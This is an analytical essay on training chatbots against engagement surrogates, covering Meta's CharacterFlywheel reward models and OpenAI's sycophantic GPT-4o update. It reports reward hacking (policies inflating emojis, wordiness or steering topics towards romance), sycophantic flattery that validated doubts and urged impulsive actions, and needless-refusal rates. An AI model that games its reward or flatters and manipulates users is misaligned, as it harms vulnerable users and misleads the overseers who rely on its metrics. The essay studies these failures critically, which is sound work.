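Han and colleagues fitted one heart classifier and trained the Meta AI assistant against it. Another team at Meta repeated the cycle of collecting data, fitting reward models, fine-tuning and testing for 15 versions of a chatbot that plays the characters in AI Studio. Meta's *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024) presents AI Studio as a way for anyone to make and share a character, such as one that teaches cooking or helps with Instagram captions.

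Nie and colleagues call the process CharacterFlywheel. They built seven versions before the product's large-scale launch on 29 July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025, three to six weeks apart. They report the change in engagement, its confidence interval and the reward model's scores for each public version, so readers can check how well the scores tracked engagement over many rounds.

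### A landscape with unknown terrain

Nie and colleagues picture their work as climbing a mountain without a map. Each point in the landscape is a possible version of the model, and its height is how much users engage with that version. One round of climbing goes as follows:

1. Release the current model and collect conversations from users and internal testers.
2. Ask annotators to compare replies, and fit reward models to their choices and to users' reactions.
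3. Fine-tune the model a limited distance in the direction that raises the reward.
4. Compare the resulting checkpoints offline and test the best one on users for a week.
5. Start again with conversations from the new model.

The method assumes that the landscape is reasonably smooth, so that measurements near the current model predict what happens a short step away. Very short steps waste rounds, and long ones go beyond the area the data cover. In the earlier example, the company had measured only small amounts of praise, and its fitted line kept rising at 0.8 per unit indefinitely. If it moved only to x = 3 and measured again, it would find that the slope there had dropped to 0.4.

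The picture is imprecise about what the reward models estimate. They predict which of two replies an annotator would find more engaging, whereas height is the engagement of a whole model. Only an A/B test measures that, and there are eight public measurements covering about seven months. Training therefore optimizes for annotators' preferences, and the A/B test checks whether engagement also rose.

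As Nie and colleagues describe it, each version is trained from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous version's weights, so progress seems to carry over mainly through fresh data and better reward models. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its earlier checkpoints. Because that reference moves, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from its starting point.

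### Breadth and depth

The A/B tests measured two things over a week. Let Y equal 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise, and let S be the user's total engagement over the week, for example the number of messages sent. For n users and D days,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

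Breadth includes people who never used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among those who did.

Depth can mislead because a new model can change which users are included in the average. Suppose each group has 1,000 users. In the control group, 100 of them send 50 messages each. In the test group, 100 similar users send 50 messages each, and another ten send five each. The total rises from 5,000 to 5,050 messages, but depth falls from 50 to 45.9, a drop of 8 per cent, although nobody uses the product less. Conversely, a model that drives away occasional users can raise depth. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people decide whether to engage after the test has begun. Averaging messages over all assigned users, including those who send none, would avoid the problem.

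### Annotators as the main surrogate

The main reward model was a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model of annotators' choices. In static annotation, the annotators read a recorded conversation and compared alternative final replies. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character and compared two replies at every turn. Nie and colleagues filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to score replies by those features alone.

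Meta preferred annotators because data on users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas it could control the quality and mix of the annotations. This adds a step between the reward model and engagement, since the model predicts the annotators' judgments and the annotators have to anticipate what will keep other people chatting.

Annotators often disagree about that. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair. Training on the new comparisons barely changed how often the pointwise reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator, which was 59.0 per cent before training and 58.9 to 60.2 per cent after, depending on how the researchers prepared the labels. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8 to about 71 per cent, so noise in the test labels had hidden most of the improvement. Noise in the training labels did much less harm. Models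 trained on single opinions did about as well on the unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous pairs.

The team also fitted classifiers to five kinds of user signal, including love reactions, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept two, which predict whether the user writes again within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. The two classifiers helped rank candidate replies for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but Nie and colleagues advise against using them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

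They give four reasons. Users tend not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do reward the concrete answer that follows, so the classifier learns to favour wordy answers over questions. Many reactions come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-night wishes. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can predict reactions well by recognising the topic. Finally, it relies too much on how satisfied the user sounded in earlier turns.

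A policy can directly exploit the bias towards farewells and wordy answers, as Meta AI did with its goodbyes, because it affects the choice between two replies to the same message. Topic and earlier mood are mostly settled before the model replies, so whatever they add to the score is the same for every candidate and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. They still do harm, because a classifier that relies on them has learned less about the reply itself. A policy can also exploit the topic bias by changing the subject. If romantic role-play earns the most thumbs-up, a character that turns a conversation about cooking towards romance may score higher without having written anything better.

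Work on a different product gives some support for using user signals only for ranking. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to 39 signals from users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They used weighted sums of the model's predictions to choose among candidate replies, and first tried these sums on simulated users.

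Single signals caused problems there too. Selecting replies that would draw long messages from users also drew more distress. Selecting for agreement alone achieved 95 per cent of the predicted retention gain from a mix of 26 signals, but Zhu and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, and rewarding such signs of approval made users write less. When they used the mix of 26 as a GRPO reward, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words and users disengaged more often, although the reward penalised disengagement. They conclude that a reward that works for selecting replies can be unsafe to optimise. Preference training on the selected replies did raise retention in a live test, so user signals can be useful if the method limits how strongly training optimises them.

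### How quickly the reward models aged

Nie and colleagues refitted their preference model whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived, and measured how well each model ranked later batches. For each batch, the table compares the pairwise accuracy (in per cent) of the latest model available beforehand with that of the model refitted on data that included that batch.

| New batch (2024) | Static: before refitting | Static: after | Interactive: before refitting | Interactive: after |
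|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| 18 November | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| 29 December | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

A reward model four to six weeks old was still modestly better than chance at picking the preferred reply in static conversations, but close to chance in interactive ones. Each refit restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches.

During training, the policy writes new replies that probably resemble the next batch more than the last one, so the reward model's accuracy on them may be closer to the figures before refitting than to those after it. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as new product features or different annotators, although the team kept its annotation guidelines largely constant. The paper also doesn't explain how the team separated test pairs from training pairs within a batch, so the recovery may have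 been smaller than it appears.

Low accuracy is compatible with real gains, as Meta's advertisement writer showed with a reward model that was right 57 per cent of the time. But it can also make the reward model exaggerate. Before the launch, human judges and a reward model each compared versions 2 to 7 with their predecessors. The reward model preferred the newer version in 56.3 per cent of comparisons on average, and the human judges in 51.3 per cent. Ordinary errors could account for most of that difference. Suppose that people agree with the reward model's choice at a rate a, whichever version it chose. A reward-model win rate of w then implies a human win rate of

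$$0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

With a = 0.61, the September model's accuracy on interactive conversations from its own batch, a reward-model win rate of 56.3 per cent corresponds to a human win rate of 51.4 per cent. A reward model can thus show a clear lead for a version that people barely prefer, even without over-optimisation. If the reward model were equally accurate whichever version people preferred, its errors would pull its win rate towards 50 per cent and understate a real lead. The measured win rates don't fit that case, because the reward model gave the newer versions a larger lead than the human judges did.

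Fresh data also helped in training the policy. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint twice with reinforcement learning, once using conversations with the latest released model as prompts and once using conversations with earlier versions. The policy wrote its own replies in both runs, so only the preceding conversations differed. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. They take this as support for sampling close to the current policy. However, recent conversations also reflect current users, topics and features, and the test can't separate these effects from closeness to the policy. Either explanation favours using recent conversations as prompts.

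### Emojis the reward model could not detect

The team also found that correcting a reward model does not always correct the policy. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history. Language models imitate the style of earlier turns, so a habit in the prompts can persist and grow even when it doesn't affect the reward. They now clean the prompts as well as the reward model's data. Their clean-up program also removes stock phrases such as "OMG", which had appeared in about 4 per cent of replies.

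Imitation could explain why emojis persisted, but it is a weaker explanation for why they more than doubled. Policy gradient training makes a token more likely, on average, only if replies containing it score higher than other replies to the same prompt. Emojis probably increased because they accompanied wording that the reward model favoured, such as exclamations or a cheerful tone. A run with emojis removed from the prompts would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. If the second explanation is right, a developer who hides a feature from the reward model must also look for other features that tend to occur with it.

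### Results for the eight public versions

The paper's appendix lists A/B test results and win rates under the pointwise reward model, both compared with the previous version. One win rate comes from conversations with real users and the other from internal ones. Lifts are in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
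|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 (September) | +1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 (September) | +2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 (October) | +4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 (November) | +0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8 | 57.3 |
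| 14 (February) | +8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 (March) | +0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight versions had a positive lift in both breadth and depth. Nie and colleagues write in their introduction that seven did, but seven is the count for each metric separately. Version 8 had no positive lift in breadth, and version 12 had none in depth. If one counts only results whose interval excludes zero, five versions improved breadth, five improved depth, and four improved both.

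These are still large gains for a live product. If every test measured a lasting change from the previous version, the lifts would multiply to about 21 per cent for breadth and 74 per cent for depth. The long-run effect could well be smaller, because each test lasted a week and people may try a changed character more at first. The team also warns that model updates did not cause all of the growth in its cumulative chart.

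### What happened in version 12

Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. The reward model scored its reply above the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of user prompts, but on only 43.7 per cent of internal prompts. In the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

Nie and colleagues attribute the problem to over-optimisation. They say reinforcement learning pushed the policy into areas where the reward model was unreliable, and the policy overfitted to the kind of user traffic used to train the reward model. According to one chart's caption, the two win rates come from two reward models, one trained on each kind of traffic. If that is correct, the comparison resembles Anthropic's split-data check.

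The fall in depth is modest. A version with no effect on depth would show a drop of this size about one time in 50, so version 12 probably did some harm, though it may have been slight. An influx of occasional users, as in the example above, probably doesn't explain the drop, because breadth stayed flat. The test shows that the largest predicted improvement of the series brought users no measurable benefit.

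The published evidence doesn't show clearly what was wrong with the replies. Nie and colleagues blame aggressive use of emojis, and report that the share of replies with emojis changed by 238.5 per cent over the project. But in their appendix, that share fell from 27.8 per cent in version 1 to 15.9 per cent in version 11, and was 16.7 per cent in version 12. The 238.5 per cent figure matches the growth in the share of replies with lists, from 3.9 to 13.2 per cent, and several other percentages in the same passage also belong to different rows of the table.

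The remaining measures barely changed. From version 11 to version 12, the average reply fell from 50.8 to 50.2 tokens, and needless refusals on user traffic fell from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. A team watching only these statistics would have had no reason to expect a failure.

User signals may have contributed to the failure of version 12. Nie and colleagues cite that failure as one reason for using their user-signal classifiers only to rank training samples, which suggests that they had trained version 12 directly against those classifiers. They never say so, and elsewhere they describe the failure as a problem with the preference model.

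### Testing the 65 per cent ceiling

After version 12, the team adopted the rule that reward-model win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and that a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic is a warning sign. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and that the success of those versions confirms the rule.

The appendix gives the ceiling much less support. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic, and version 11, before the rule existed, had 66.5 per cent. These two had the largest breadth gains of all eight versions, and depth rose by more than 10 per cent in both. Even with version 12 included, the three versions with win rates above 65 per cent raised breadth by an average of 4.4 per cent and depth by 8.8 per cent, compared with 1.2 and 6.6 per cent for the five below.

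A second reward model, which reads both replies together, fits the rule better. It put version 12 at 66.8 per cent, just above the limit, and version 14 at 64.0, just below it, but the appendix gives its results only for the last four versions. Elsewhere in the paper, Nie and colleagues mention a limit of 70 per cent. All eight pointwise results are consistent with that limit, though the best version for breadth and the worst for depth, which fall on opposite sides of it, are only 2.6 points apart.

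There is also no general reason to consider a 65 per cent win rate dangerous. When the reward model that selects the replies also judges them, best-of-2 sampling beats a single draw 67 per cent of the time, and best-of-4 beats it 80 per cent of the time. Chai used best-of-4 and its retention rose. Best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely any one reply can become, whereas fine-tuning can reach 70 per cent by adding to most replies one habit that the reward model overrates. The win rate alone doesn't distinguish such a habit from a broad, mild improvement.

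Version 12 stands out more clearly when the two kinds of traffic are compared, because its win rate was 27 points higher on user traffic than on internal traffic. The difference was 11 points for version 14 and below 6 points in either direction for the other six versions. This sign also has a sensible explanation, since a real improvement should usually show up in both kinds of conversation.

Still, the evidence that the gap warns of a bad version comes from a single failure. A measurement unrelated to engagement has a one in eight chance of peaking in the version that failed, and the team tracked dozens of measurements. The gap is worth watching, but nobody can yet estimate how often relying on it would let a bad version through or block a good one.

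Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic had a correlation of about 0.1 with the lift in depth and 0.5 with the lift in breadth. With only eight points, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for breadth runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Leaving out version 12 raises the correlations to 0.55 and 0.85, so the surrogate may have been informative in ordinary rounds and failed in that one. However, leaving out a point because it fits badly is a poor way to judge a predictor, and a company most needs the prediction in a round like that.

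The 0.95 correlation at Meta AI came from a classifier that predicted the same signal the A/B tests measured, on models that had not been trained against it. CharacterFlywheel's reward model had neither advantage, and its record is probably closer to what a company should expect when it optimises for engagement over many rounds.

The choice of ceiling also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A failed version takes up a week of testing on a tenth of the traffic, and the test detects the failure. A strict limit of 65 per cent would have ruled out versions 11 and 14 as released, although the team might have kept part of the gain by releasing earlier checkpoints from the same runs. A cautious limit is easier to justify if a failure would do harm that a one-week test can't detect.

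### Other causes of the gains

The tests compare complete releases, which differed in more than their training against the reward model. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit the feature with a 1.7 per cent gain in breadth over a text-only version, equal to version 9's entire lift. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, and the team names that as the main driver of engagement. Neither result provides much evidence about reward models for text.

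Version 14's 8.8 per cent gain in breadth could also have come from the chatbot replying more often in the user's language. It had often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts too highly. The team collected new training examples and preference pairs to correct this. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62 to 83 per cent for Hindi, from 45 to 90 per cent for Hindi in Latin letters, and from 58 to 92 per cent for Spanish. People are likely to come back on more days if a character speaks their language. The paper doesn't give these users' share of the traffic, so readers can't work out how much of the gain they explain.

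The training data also included replies from a parallel series of Llama models with 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as large as the released ones. Training on a larger model's best answers can improve a smaller model even if the reward model only removes the worst ones.

An A/B test of two models trained alike, except that only one used the preference reward, would isolate the surrogate's contribution. The comparison of hearts at Meta AI had such a control, but the published CharacterFlywheel results do not. The CharacterFlywheel tests of recent against old prompts, and of GRPO against online DPO, used the reward model in both arms, so they are stronger evidence for particular ways of using a surrogate than for the surrogate itself.

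### Engagement as the goal

The team also had goals besides engagement, and the characters improved by several measures. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8 per cent in version 9 to 20.4 per cent in version 15. The annotators contributed directly to the first improvement by marking replies that violated the character's description and rewriting them when both alternatives failed.

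Version 7 lost some general ability. It scored 50.5 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 68.0 for the standard Llama model of the same size, and 66.6 against 86.0 on MBPP, a test of basic programming. Few people ask a role-play character for code, so a company may accept that loss, which would not show up in breadth or depth.

The more serious criticism concerns heavy users of such characters. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel Companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford points out that a companion can be made to suit its user perfectly while having no needs of its own. He worries that lawmakers will focus on age limits and neglect lonely adults. The breadth and depth metrics do not distinguish someone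 who chats every evening for lack of other company from someone who enjoys an interactive story.

Others have criticised Meta's rules for its chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* recounts a Reuters report on an internal document that allowed Meta's Messenger chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Engineered for Attachment* (2025), a blog post about a press investigation, relays a claim from unnamed insiders that Meta loosened its safeguards after Mark Zuckerberg complained that the companions were too boring. This evidence about Meta's motives is second-hand. None of these accounts shows that training against the reward models caused harm, since a company can set permissive rules with or without such training. But they make it harder to assume that more engagement with these characters is good.

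Nie and colleagues say the characters are meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They test for safety violations before release, and they cite research on both the loneliness that companions may relieve and the harm they may do. But none of the metrics they list covers loneliness, dependence, sycophancy, or whether users were glad of the time they spent. Positive sentiment in replies rose from 47 per cent in version 1 to 63 per cent in version 8, which may reflect a mix of better company and flattery.

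Another system for Ash, described in *SAGE* (2026), includes such a check. It uses a similar loop but changes the chatbot's instructions instead of its weights. In each round, the company tests one to three new sets of instructions on live users and compares how many return the next day. It excludes any candidate that does worse than before on offline tests for safety or sycophancy, however good its retention.

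Ash is a mental health product, and *SAGE* defends retention as an adequate goal because users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. Like the link between hearts and retention at Meta AI, this correlation does not establish causation. People who feel better may find it easier to keep using the app, and motivated people may both use it more and recover faster.

Meta's weekly tests could provide stronger evidence because they already assign users at random. The company could ask a sample from each group how lonely they felt and whether they wished they had spent less time chatting, then compare the answers. Such surveys are troublesome, as Zhu and colleagues note of depression questionnaires, because many people don't respond and those who do may be unusual. One week may also be too short for any effect on loneliness to appear. A longer test with a modest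 number of participants would be slow for a team that releases a new version every month, but it would measure an outcome that neither the reward model nor the engagement metrics capture.

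## Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, even though it had done well in its A/B test. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident.

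### The added reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned these ratings into a reward, but it almost certainly used a learned model to predict them, since new replies generated during training have no user ratings.

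Thumbs-up data have known faults, including the tendency Meta found for people to give them at the end of a conversation. The fault that mattered here was that users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's first post, on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation, much of it tentative:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
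| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down | As a fact |
| User feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies | As a fact |
| This feedback amplified the shift towards sycophancy | "Likely" |
| The changes together weakened the primary reward, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| Better use of feedback, memory and fresher data each played a part | "May have", as an early assessment |
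| Users' stored memories make sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither post reports a training run that left out only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed to the problem is unknown. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are less cautious, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

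OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them, and it says that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own. A small calculation shows how such changes can add up to a bad result. Suppose the starting policy writes a flattering reply 10 per cent of the time and a balanced one 90 per cent of the time. The primary reward scores the flattering reply 0.3 lower, and the KL coefficient β is 0.05. Three changes each shift the difference in score by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

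| Changes included | Score advantage of the flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.03% |
| One | −0.18 | 0.3% |
| Two | −0.06 | 3.2% |
| Three | +0.06 | 27% |

A team that tested each change alone would see flattery in three replies out of a thousand, and would probably miss it. These numbers are invented. Memory and fresher data are also not rewards, although they can affect which replies score well. A year later, OpenAI traced another odd habit to a small incentive. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that this habit developed gradually, without the drop in test scores that usually indicates a fault.

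GPT-4o had learned from user preferences before April 2025. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and the developers trained the model on a distillation of the users' choices. Since both replies answer the same person in the same conversation, these data avoid much of the confounding in thumbs ratings. They don't correct for a preference for flattery, because users are judging replies that may flatter them.

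### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

That A/B test was a weaker check than it appears. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns as the metrics for such tests. The developers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so the thumbs feedback had the same weakness as the rate of hearts in Meta AI's test.

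OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite these few people's impressions, citing the positive signals from users. A week later, the company called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which users returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

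OpenAI's posts mention "usage patterns" but not daily return, so the claim that return visits favoured HH comes only from those four unnamed employees. In response to the investigation, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the aim was to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and repeated the company's view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. She did not address the part they played in the choice of HH.

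The two accounts agree less about the warnings. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, some staff had noticed a fault that did not show up in the metrics.

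### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

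The previous version, a March update called GG, was also rather sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so many of these cases probably involved other versions.

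### A test that measured the wrong thing

The evidence suggests that the prediction gap was small. OpenAI trained the model to please users, and users in the A/B test liked it. If the four employees are right, those users also came back more often. The problem was mostly the purpose gap, the difference between doing well on these metrics and being good for the people using ChatGPT.

OpenAI's first post suggests a milder diagnosis, that the company had only relied too much on short-term feedback. On this view, users would tire of flattery, and a longer test would reveal this. The company therefore planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The public complaints partly support this view, since people who compared their experiences online in April disliked what the test group had liked.

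But many users never tired of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, enough of them protested that the company restored it for paying customers. One wrote that the new model had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion." These users were attached to GPT-4o in general rather than to HH, but they show that people can remain loyal for months to a model with this fault. Measuring return visits or satisfaction over a longer period would have counted these users in the model's favour.

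OpenAI had some earlier evidence that a rise in use is a poor sign that users are doing well. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because lonely people may use it more.

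Rare harms are also hard to see in averages. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised that share by a quarter, the standard sample-size formula implies that an A/B test would need about 360,000 users in each group to detect the increase, even with perfect detection of such users. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Retention wouldn't reveal the harm either. It would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points if all these people stopped using ChatGPT, and it would rise if they became more dependent on it.

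### Choosing releases as a form of optimisation

Even a company that never trains on retention can end up optimising for it. Developers propose an update, test it on some of their users, and release it only if the metrics are good. If the updates were random changes, this would be a simple evolutionary process in which changes that raise retention survive. This way of choosing updates also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, in which only the successful attempts change the model.

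Such changes don't necessarily make the product more useful. A chatbot can keep people using it by agreeing with them, ending a complete answer with another question, guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know, or not recommending a competitor's free feature. Developers might introduce any of these habits by accident, and it would help the update pass its test.

This optimisation is arguably weak because a test with two outcomes supplies at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If nine in ten updates pass, the average is 0.47 bits per test. Choosing one of five candidates supplies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Each of ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons can also supply up to one bit, but there were millions of them a day. By this measure, training influences a model far more than release decisions do.

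But even a few bits of selection can have a large effect when candidates already differ in the trait that matters. Suppose a company chooses the best of five candidates by their A/B results, and flattery correlates at 0.5 with those results. The best of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will on average be 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. If each new set of candidates varies by the same amount around the previous winner, five rounds raise flattery by an average of 2.9 standard deviations while using under 12 bits.

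OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so five rounds is realistic. It is less certain that each round builds on the last. OpenAI describes each update as involving new post-training, so a trait may carry over through the data and methods rather than the weights. Noisy tests would also slow the drift, and it may not occur at all if staff reject flattering candidates.

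The proposed updates are also not random. In April 2025, training had already made the model flatter users by pushing it towards replies they liked, and the A/B test then favoured a candidate with that tendency. The test mainly affected a single decision, the one to release the model, by outweighing the objections of staff who might otherwise have stopped it.

Test results can have a larger effect when they change how developers train the next model. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that had learned heavily from user signals were little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. According to the Journal report in Low, this success led engineers to keep relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make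 the model unsafe. The decision to use such a method is only one bit, but the model then learns from all the information the method collects. Counting bits per test therefore understates the influence of A/B tests when their results also determine what the company trains on.

### User signals since the incident

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added evaluations for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early test for users willing to give direct feedback. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback against expert review.

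OpenAI continued to let usage guide its decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, Altman said the company would decide when to retire the model by watching how many people used it. In October, Turley told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

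In December 2025, Altman went further and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", adding that it should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. The Journal reports that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily active users as "a 'wow' bump". That is an insider's impression of an internal dashboard, and better models could also bring growth for other reasons, so the effect of the signals alone is hard to judge.

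OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* notes that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat, so the figure was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-4o hard to access.

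Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026, but cautions that the reported cases don't by themselves prove the chatbot caused it. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It has not said in any of these statements how much weight user signals now have in training, so outsiders have to judge by how the models behave. Independent results are encouraging so far. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

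## Simulated audiences as the surrogate

OpenAI learned how its flattering update affected people only after releasing it. A developer can instead train against simulated users, where a second language model plays the user and its reactions serve as the reward. Researchers use this method to study harmful outcomes because bad advice to a simulated gambler hurts no one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that repeatedly deploying their models to real people would have been very costly and might have raised ethical issues.

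### A language model in the user's place

A simulated user can write the user's next message, supply the reward, or do both. Williams and colleagues asked theirs to rate each reply from 1 to 10. They took the probability the simulating model gave to each rating k and used the average as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k\mid x,y)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a rating of 8, 30 per cent to 9 and 10 per cent to 3, the reward is the expected rating, 7.8.

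Meta fitted its heart classifier to a million real replies. A prompted simulator's ratings depend on its general training and on the instructions that describe the person it simulates, not on anyone's reactions to the product. It therefore needs no users, but it also has no user data to correct its errors.

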